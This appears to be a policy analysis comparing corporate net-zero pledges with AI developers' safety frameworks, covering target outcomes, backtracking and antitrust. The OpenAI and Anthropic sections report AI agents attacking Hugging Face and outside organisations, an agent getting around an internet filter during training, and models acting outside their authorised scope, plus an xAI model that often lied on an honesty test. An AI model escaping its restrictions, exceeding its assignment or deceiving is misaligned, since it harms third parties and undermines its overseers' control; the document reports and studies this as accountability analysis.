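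Sun and colleagues also asked whether the cleanest or the dirtiest companies in each industry benefited more. The dirtiest have more easy cuts left to make, but the cleanest have more experience of making them. In the main analysis, which compared the top and bottom 10%, they found no difference. When they widened the groups to 20% and 25%, the cleaner companies cut emissions faster after adopting a target. This result needs confirmation because it depends on the cutoff. If it holds up, validation helps the cleaner companies, which need it least, while the dirtiest adopt targets without improving.

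Some targets may have required no new effort. Sun and colleagues cite research by Giesekam and others, who found that companies had achieved many validated targets within the year the SBTi approved them. A company can choose a target it is about to meet, have it validated, and report success a few months later. Its base-year figures and emissions cuts can be genuine even if it would have made the same cuts without the target.

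So far, validated carbon targets do not seem to have drawn companies' money and attention away from other matters, such as water use or working conditions, as critics had feared. Sun and colleagues found no effect on companies' overall environmental and social scores. These scores combine many indicators, so they could miss harm in one area.

### What happened to targets due in 2020

Nobody can check a 2050 pledge yet, but many companies had earlier set targets for 2020. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang searched for the reported outcomes of these targets at 1,041 companies. They then checked sustainability reports, press releases and news databases to see whether anyone had noticed the outcomes.

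| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared, with no reported outcome | 320 | 31% |

Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% had met their target, but another 320 companies reported nothing. If half of those missed their targets, the failure rate for the whole group would be about 24%, compared with 12% among companies that reported. The true rate could be higher, because companies with bad news have more reason to stay quiet. The pandemic cut travel and industrial output in 2020, which probably helped some companies meet targets they would otherwise have missed.

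Lu and colleagues found no media coverage of any of the targets that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), which covers their Nature Climate Change paper, gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. By then the airline had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

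Even companies that reported a failure attracted little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had not fully met their target, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure, and the media covered just three of the failures. The companies had admitted all three in their reports, so journalists seem to have relied on companies to disclose them.

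The companies that missed their targets also faced no clear penalty. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings, or the number of shareholder proposals. Announcing a new target, by contrast, brought wide coverage and higher scores from some rating agencies, so a company could benefit from a pledge it didn't keep.

These targets were much shorter-term than net-zero pledges, and companies set them when fewer outsiders were watching. The Net Zero Tracker and similar projects now keep records that would make it easier to notice if targets disappeared in 2030. But the records only help if somebody checks them when the targets fall due, which is easy to arrange. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce the date of their emissions results in advance, as they do for their earnings.

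### Large American companies since 2021

More recent figures give some idea of progress toward 2030 targets. *Emission Impossible*, the Conference Board's 2026 report, covers S&P 500 companies with climate targets. Between 2021 and 2025, scope 1 emissions were flat or rising at 58% of those with scope 1 targets. The corresponding shares were 40% for scope 2 and 62% for scope 3.

The Conference Board cautions that these figures don't prove a company will miss its target. A utility might burn more gas for a few years and then close its coal plants in 2029. Many businesses were also still recovering from the pandemic in the starting year, 2021, so a company that has merely returned to normal will look as if it has failed to cut emissions. Still, a company with a 2030 target that made no progress in four years now has to make the entire cut in five.

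Companies' own managers share these doubts. In a Conference Board poll of corporate sustainability executives, only 24% said they were confident about most of their targets. More than half expected cost or competition for capital to make their companies adjust or delay targets. The growth of AI adds to this pressure because data centres need electricity and investment. Amazon's scope 2 emissions rose 34% in 2025, and data centres were a major cause.

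Scope 2 emissions look best partly because of how companies count them. Median scope 2 emissions at S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% when calculated from the electricity grids they used, and by about 59% when companies could also count clean power contracts and certificates. NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero scope 2 emissions by the second method while still using electricity from grids that rely partly on fossil fuels.

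The Conference Board's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the targets had an effect. Without a target, a company whose emissions stayed flat might have increased them by 20%. The figures do show that having a target is a poor predictor of falling emissions over four years, although a customer or investor reading an annual report would most likely assume that a company with a target is reducing its emissions.

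### Scoring AI companies on their White House commitments

In July 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

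Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases taken directly from the text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators covering cybersecurity, insider threat detection, and limits on which staff have access. For each indicator, a company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described.

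Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies scored by far the lowest on model weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged about half of the available points.

These scores measure public evidence of conduct, which can differ a lot from the conduct itself. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill most of the others in private and still score zero. This is especially likely for weight security, since a detailed account of how a company guards its models would also help thieves. Some commitments hardly applied to certain signatories, such as companies that mostly don't develop models themselves. A zero from Wang and colleagues is therefore a bit like one of the climate targets that disappeared,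 because nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its promise.

A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work from before July of that year could count toward its score. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, but this may not mean that companies improve with time, because the earliest signatories also included most of the largest developers, which already had safety teams and published a lot. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Net-zero pledges have the same selection problem. The scores also come from a single date, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with.

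Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments publish a report after about six months, explaining what they did to meet each one and what they changed because of the commitments. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the commitments' effect, but a journalist or former employee could contradict a specific claim, such as hiring a security team in October.

### Testing a framework against events

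A study like Dietz and Hastreiter's would be very hard to do for AI safety frameworks, because there are few developers to compare and models seldom cross the highest thresholds. More of the evidence therefore has to come from individual cases. The most informative are those in which following a framework would require the developer to give something up, and OpenAI had several in the summer and autumn of 2026.

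The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development. If it has not yet specified safeguards for that level, it is supposed to halt further development until it has.

The background to all of these cases is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that AI agents it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

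### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reports that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected organisations. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

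The written framework more plausibly affected what OpenAI did in this case than in any other from 2026. It requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI restricted internal work before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. A company with no framework might have waited until release to worry about misuse. The framework also gave OpenAI a category for the model, which made the danger public and let outsiders ask what the company would do about it.

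But the framework doesn't fully explain OpenAI's response. The announcement came 18 days after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The attack was evidence of what its models could do, but it also gave OpenAI a strong reason to be seen acting. OpenAI also paused only some of the work. That satisfied the rule on halting development only if the company had already specified Critical-level safeguards and applied them to the work that continued, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had done both.

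The release depends heavily on those safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show that the public version is unsafe, because it has the filters on and refuses advanced cyber requests. But they show why the most important word in the framework's rule is "sufficient", whose meaning OpenAI decides.

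### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting rewards for completing tasks, but only to runs meant to prepare models for release. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026).

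OpenAI seems to have chosen this pause because of the Hugging Face attack. The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so attacking a website during a test doesn't cross one. The Critical-level rule might have required a halt for Astra itself, since the attack suggested that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents. But that rule sets no fixed length for a halt, and two weeks looks more like the time engineers needed for repairs. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) suggests that the company regarded its existing rules as inadequate.

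A wider pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

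On either account, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. The framework may have supported the decision more than it did in August, because by the time of the September pause OpenAI had formally placed Astra at the Critical level. An agent that escapes its restrictions during training is also good evidence that the safeguards on development aren't sufficient. OpenAI set a condition for ending the September pause instead of a date, saying it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That resembles the conditional promise in a framework, although "confident" is no easier to check than "appropriate".

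### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company dropped that plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, a model told to fix one program might start changing others.

Of these cases, this one is closest in timing to how a safety framework is meant to work. The developer tested a model before release, got a bad result and held the model back, at a real commercial cost. But the test measured what the model tends to do, while the framework's thresholds depend on what it is able to do. A weak model that ignores instructions might therefore not cross a threshold, though a very capable model would, even if it always followed them.

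The framework could still have required the decision indirectly. It requires OpenAI to have safeguards against model misbehavior before releasing a model at the High level or above. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor. If so, a model that acted outside its assignment would have failed that requirement, and OpenAI could not have released it without breaking its own rules. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to hold it back. Its agents had already caused several embarrassing incidents, a Senate investigation had begun, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions.

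Anthropic's conduct over the same summer makes it harder to give written frameworks much of the credit for such pauses. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Only months earlier, Anthropic had loosened its written commitment to pause, yet it paused after an incident, much as OpenAI did.

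A framework might still affect decisions made between incidents, when there is less pressure to be careful, but those decisions are also the hardest for outsiders to see. OpenAI could make its own cases much more informative by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's dated recommendation for each pause and the clause the group relied on. The dates would show whether the group had called for a pause before the incident or only after it. These records would also help California's attorney general enforce SB 53.

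## How commitments are weakened or withdrawn

A company that finds a commitment too costly can backtrack, which means weakening, narrowing, delaying or dropping the commitment after making it. Backtracking is easy to miss because the company can keep using the words "net zero" or "safety framework".

Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, collected cases from the Net Zero Tracker's database, including the first four in this table.

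| Form | Example | How the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | Tractor Supply, an American farm retailer, dropped all its climate targets | Last item in a five-point list, outside its sustainability reports |
| Later date | HSBC moved net zero for its operations, travel and supply chain from 2030 to 2050 | Web page saying it had "revisited" the target |
| Lower number | Volvo changed its 2030 target from a 75% cut to 65–75% | Press release describing an "adjustment" |
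| Narrower coverage | Wells Fargo dropped its scope 3 targets | Drop-down section of a web page |
| Target recast as an aspiration | Shell's chief executive made net zero by 2050 depend on government policy | Conference remarks |
| Silent lapse | Finnair's 2020 target disappeared | No mention in its financial statements |

A small change to a target can weaken it more than it seems to. Volvo can meet its new target by cutting emissions 65% instead of 75%, which allows 40% more emissions (35% of the original level rather than 25%).

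### Telling a retreat from a justified revision

Companies sometimes have good reasons to weaken a promise. Suppose Harrow Ceramics, a fictional tile maker, had promised to run its kilns on hydrogen by 2030, and scientists then found that leaking hydrogen would cancel most of the climate benefit. Harrow should then change its plan, but dropping it because natural gas had become cheaper would be backtracking.

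Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Did the company learn something that it could not reasonably have known when it made the promise?
2. Does the new fact affect how much good the promise would do, or only what it would cost to keep?
3. Did the company change only as much as the new fact required?
4. Did it explain the change openly, before the promise fell due?

A company's earlier revisions are also evidence of why it changes its promises. Unexpected information should sometimes lead to a stricter promise, so a company that has only loosened its promises is probably responding to something else.

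The second question is the hardest to apply, because a target can turn out to be nearly impossible to meet. When a group of banks loosened its climate rules in 2025, an executive at First Abu Dhabi Bank said that in 2021 they had a very different understanding of what was achievable, according to The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally*. That is a fair point about how fast a bank's clients can cut their emissions, but a weaker excuse for the bank's choice of whom to lend to. The SBTi's "best-efforts" rule depends on the same distinction between what a company couldn't do and what it chose not to do.

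### The fifty largest companies

In November 2026 the Net Zero Tracker published its first analysis of backtracking, covering the world's 50 largest listed companies. It checked their long-term and interim targets for weaker milestones, narrower coverage of emissions, and commitments that had become aspirations. More companies seem to have weakened or dropped targets than strengthened them. Most of the negative changes have come since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

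This is consistent with 92% of all tracked governments and companies keeping the same or a similar target status over the year, because status mainly records the kind of target an organisation has. HSBC still had a net-zero target after its revision, although it had given itself 20 more years.

The 92% that did not change status also include many organisations with no target to weaken, as about 38% of those tracked have neither a long-term nor a short-term emissions target. If none of these changed status, the 8% that did were about 13% of the rest, and some of that 8% were adopting targets.

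DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* reports that the accounting firm PwC looked at over 4,000 companies in 2025 and found that 84% had kept or raised their climate commitments, while 16% had scaled them back. Backtracking therefore seems to be limited to a minority of companies overall but more common among the very largest. But any list of the 50 largest companies includes many banks and several oil companies, which may partly explain why backtracking on the list is concentrated in those industries.

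In September 2025 the Tracker's lead, John Lang, told the Blavatnik School of Government that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". It was concentrated in those sectors, but Volvo and Tractor Supply had also backtracked.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050, and each set its own interim targets for the most polluting industries. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

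In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 American states demanded documents from the country's six largest banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They suspected an antitrust violation, because competing banks that agree to stop lending to coal companies may be organising an illegal boycott. The alliance argued that each bank set its targets independently, and no court ruled on the issue.

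The six banks stayed for two more years despite state investigations, then all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump's victory meant that federal officials might soon take the states' side, and in November Texas and ten other states had sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street for allegedly working together to reduce coal production. ESG Dive (2025) reports that BlackRock left a similar alliance of asset managers in January and that the group soon suspended its activities.

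Departures from the insurers' net-zero alliance are better evidence that antitrust pressure can lead companies to withdraw even without an election. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members, and several of the largest left within weeks. States regulate insurance in America, so their threats probably worried insurers more than they worried banks.

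The exits from the banking alliance spread to Canada and then further abroad. In April 2025 the remaining members relaxed their rules and no longer required banks to align their targets with 1.5°C. More than 80% of members voted, and 90% of those supported the change. The change was partly meant to attract banks from countries with less ambitious climate policies, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer.

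On 27 August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with published guidance. UNEP FI (2025), the finance initiative that hosted the alliance, described this as the best way to keep supporting banks. On 3 October the members voted to close the alliance immediately. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) connects the closure to mass departures and to American lawmakers' claims that membership broke antitrust rules.

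The guidance and many of the targets remain in place. UNEP FI says its resources helped banks set more than 500 industry-specific targets, which belong to the individual banks. But no organisation now holds the banks to a common minimum or a deadline. Wells Fargo, one of the first banks to leave, dropped its scope 3 targets about two months later.

### Shell's moving target

Shell's main climate target is for its carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of energy sold. In 2017 it said it aimed to cut this by about 20% by 2035. It raised the figure to 30% in 2020 and 45% in 2021, when it also set a target of 20% for 2030. In March 2024 it dropped the 2035 target and loosened the 2030 target to 15–20%.

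The company still aims for net zero in 2050, but most of the reduction now falls after 2030. A 15% cut between 2016 and 2030 averages about 1.1 percentage points a year. The remaining 85% would have to be cut over the next 20 years, at 4.25 points a year, with no interim target.

Shell's two reasons were that it expected to sell less electricity than planned and that it was uncertain how fast the energy transition would go. The first was largely Shell's own business decision, and the second was just as true in 2021, so neither is a strong justification under the four questions. Shell was only slightly more open about the changes than some companies. Tatlow found them in small print on page 49 of a report, though they were next to the old figures. In 2024 Shell also added an ambition to cut the total emissions from customers' use of its oil products, which an intensity target doesn't limit.

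In April 2026 Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, described the company's objective as being "a net zero business in a net zero world". According to longform.social, he said net zero by 2050 was possible if governments supported it with policy. Shell's dated promise has started to become conditional on what others do.

Other European oil companies have also weakened or withdrawn climate commitments. Energy Live News reports that the think tank Carbon Tracker lowered bp's grade from a D, the best in its industry comparison, to an F after bp abandoned earlier plans.

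### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest AI case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the text said the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

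That promise always had some conditions. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made this exception the main principle. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix sets out when the company will still delay a model for safety.

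| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell | Pause | Anthropic uses its judgement |

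The third and fourth rows are the most likely in a close race. Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its rivals before either commitment to delay applies, and that evidence will often be missing because rivals' safeguards are hard to observe from outside.

The delay commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that can dramatically speed up AI research. A model that helped people make biological weapons but could not speed up research that much would not trigger the commitments. Anthropic does promise to keep or improve its existing protections against such weapons whatever its competitors do.

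Version 3.0 added some useful requirements. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, seek outside review of some of these reports, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, though the company says these goals are not hard commitments.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

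Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique for the watchdog group the Midas Project, and notes that Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Karnofsky's worry is a good one, but it supports having somebody else run the tests at least as much as it supports removing the pause.

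Of the four questions, the change does poorly on the one about new evidence. Rivals were already competing in 2023, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The evidence that had changed most was about Anthropic's own models. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought extra requirements, though not necessarily a pause.

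Anthropic does much better on openness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with saying in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, objected that if the promise had always depended on rivals, the policy could have said so directly. The footnote did say something similar, but few readers would have seen it as central to the policy.

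Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This indicates something of the company's intentions but doesn't commit it to pausing.

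California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but it did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its policy. Gallagher reports that Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. The detailed policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could remove its strongest promise without changing the document it must follow by law.

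### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers had similar clauses before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says more generally that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's "uniquely enable" test can have much the same effect.

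These clauses can release developers from their commitments one after another, as each cites the weak safeguards of those before it. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The same kind of clause can also support cooperation. In its appendix, Anthropic says, in effect, that it will match the safest conduct of its competitors if all of them are careful. If four developers made that promise and could check each other's safeguards, each would have a reason to stay careful. At present they mostly can't check each other's safeguards, which is another argument for the outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

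In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The finding is easiest to verify for Anthropic, because anyone can compare its earlier and later texts. For the other companies, the finding depends more on how much weight a reader gives to clauses like these.

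### Whether competition explains both retreats

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Oil companies can make a similar case. A European company that invests in wind farms may earn less than an American one that keeps drilling, and investors can move their money. Most of the executives polled for *Emission Impossible* also saw cost or competition for capital as a threat to their climate targets.

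Competition alone can't explain why the retreat is concentrated among banks and oil companies, because nearly every company has competitors and most have kept their climate targets. Oil companies differ from most others in that their pledges restrict the product they make money from. A software company can buy clean electricity and sell as much software as before, while an oil company eventually has to sell less oil. AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect, because a promise to pause applies to their most valuable product.

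Distant commitments are easy to make, and companies reconsider them when they are about to require sacrifices. Shell weakened its 2030 target when 2030 was six years away, and Anthropic rewrote its policy as its models approached a threshold. The banks are a partial exception, since they left mainly because of politics and legal risk, though many had also found their targets harder to meet than they expected.

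Developers have also paused without being forced to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a company that pauses releases can keep developing models internally. Still, competition doesn't make every pause impossible. It seems to discourage developers less from pausing than from promising in advance to pause for however long it takes, whatever their rivals do.

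### Antitrust and joint AI commitments

Developers that won't pause alone could agree to pause together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. An agreement between competitors to hold back their best products would restrict competition more directly than anything the banks promised.

Good intentions would not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would have to argue something close to that.

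Other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. Developers can usually share test methods or information about incidents, and each can adopt a common safety standard, as long as they don't use it to exclude rivals or fix release dates. The Seoul commitments are fairly safe because each company writes its own framework. But the banks also set their own targets, under a UN body, and state officials investigated them.

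Anthropic's appendix leaves the decision to Anthropic, so it does not create an agreement with competitors. But a lawyer might worry that a public promise to hold back if every competitor does the same looks like an invitation to collude. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes challenged such invitations even when nobody accepted them.

The politics are currently more favourable for AI developers than they were for the banks. State attorneys general attacked climate alliances for doing too much, but many of them have pressed AI companies to do more. In August 2025, for example, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. Attitudes could change, however. Private companies can also sue for triple damages, and a customer that lost money because of a joint pause would have a reason to do so.

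Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to pause, but a minor one to shared safety standards. Developers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A law requiring all of them to pause under the same conditions would be better, because they would not need an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

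### What a version history would show

Anthropic keeps a public list of every version of its policy, with a marked-up comparison for several of the smaller updates. The dates show how soon before a rule would have applied Anthropic changed it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but narrowing a requirement so soon before it takes effect needs a particularly good explanation.

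A policy's revision history also shows whether its rules have been loosened or tightened. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2026 it made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce, world-class expertise, whereas before it only had to significantly help a team of experts. But the damage now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, while the old text required far greater damage. In the change log, Anthropic says the revision will "better track the threat model of concern", so readers would have to compare the two texts to notice these changes.

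The log is least helpful for version 3.0, where it matters most. The entry describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere, and Anthropic's list of versions has no marked-up comparison for it. A good log would list each promise the company removed or weakened, the reason for the change, and whether any model was close to the relevant threshold at the time.

Tatlow's recommendations for climate targets include archiving past versions, explaining changes plainly, and publicizing them as much as the original announcement. The Net Zero Tracker plans to release a tool in early 2027 that will make changes to companies' targets easier to follow. Anthropic similarly keeps a record of changes to its safety roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to improve the company's internal search for ways around its safeguards,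 along with the target date of January 2027 and the date in October 2026 when the company says it met the goal.

A company can also weaken a commitment by reinterpreting it without changing the text, which even a complete change log wouldn't show. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. To reveal cases like this, a developer would also have to record which model came near a limit, which clause applied, and how the company interpreted it.

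## How far the comparison holds

The case for using net-zero pledges as a precedent for AI safety frameworks has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Net-zero pledges and AI safety frameworks are both voluntary promises by companies whose activity can harm outsiders.
2. With net zero, the form of the promise spread faster than its substance.
3. Integrity criteria, validation and ratings then raised the substance.
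4. The conditions that let those tools work also exist in AI.
5. So AI policymakers should copy the tools.

### Voluntary promises about harm to others

Cement makers and AI companies both earn the profits and write their own promises, while other people bear much of the harm. A family whose house floods may never have bought any cement, and a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, compares AI's societal risks to sea level rise. No single company's emissions cause sea level rise, and the societal risks from AI will probably also come from many systems together. The paper concludes that unilateral commitments are poor tools for such risks and can't replace public policy, although it argues that frameworks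 still do more good than harm.

The comparison fits some AI dangers better than others. If nine of ten companies with equal emissions stop emitting, total emissions fall by 90%. If nine of ten developers prevent their models from helping someone make a pathogen and the tenth doesn't, that person can use the tenth developer's model. A company's emissions cut does a little good whatever its competitors do, but a developer's safeguards may do a great deal of good or almost none, depending on what other developers do. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, because California requires large developers to publish and follow them.

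Neither point weakens the premise much. The harm still falls on outsiders, and California still lets developers choose most of the content of their safety frameworks. If anything, the example of the tenth developer shows that outsiders should look most closely at the least careful company, whereas climate analysts can learn a lot from averages.

### Form before substance

By 2024, 63% of the large companies in Dietz and Hastreiter's sample had announced a net-zero target. In 2026, only 11% of the companies with targets in the Net Zero Tracker's database met all seven of the tracker's criteria.

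Planning time can't explain most of the gap. Some delay is normal, because a board can promise net zero quickly but engineers may need a year or more to plan how to get there. But the Tracker had already counted 417 companies with targets in December 2020, and only about 137 companies met all the criteria in 2026. Even if all 137 were among the original 417, about two-thirds of that group still failed to meet all the criteria more than five years later.

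### Whether the tools raised the substance

The number of companies meeting the Tracker's criteria roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, and the SBTi rejects targets that are too shallow. But most of this improvement is in what companies have put in writing, and some of it may only reflect that the Tracker's volunteers got better at searching. Neither Hastreiter's study of investor pressure nor the studies of pledges and validated targets found a clear, general effect on emissions.

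Defenders of the tools can reply that factories take many years to rebuild, so the effect on emissions may not be visible yet. A precise pledge is also useful because outsiders can tell when a company breaks it. Both points are reasonable, but AI policymakers should rely only on the weaker premise they support, that the tools improved what companies promised and may have improved what they did.

### Whether AI offers the same conditions

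The climate tools worked as well as they did because outsiders could compare many companies, follow them for years, find investors who cared about the results, and get data that companies didn't fully control. They also had time to correct mistakes. Outsiders can compare AI safety frameworks too. Several groups already rate them, and anyone can apply a checklist to a framework as easily as to a climate pledge. But AI lacks a common unit of risk, and it differs from climate in five other ways that affect outside checking.

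The small number of AI developers mostly makes checking easier. Specialists could spend weeks at each of about a dozen developers, which the SBTi could never do with the companies it checks. But a dozen is too few for a statistical study of whether frameworks work.

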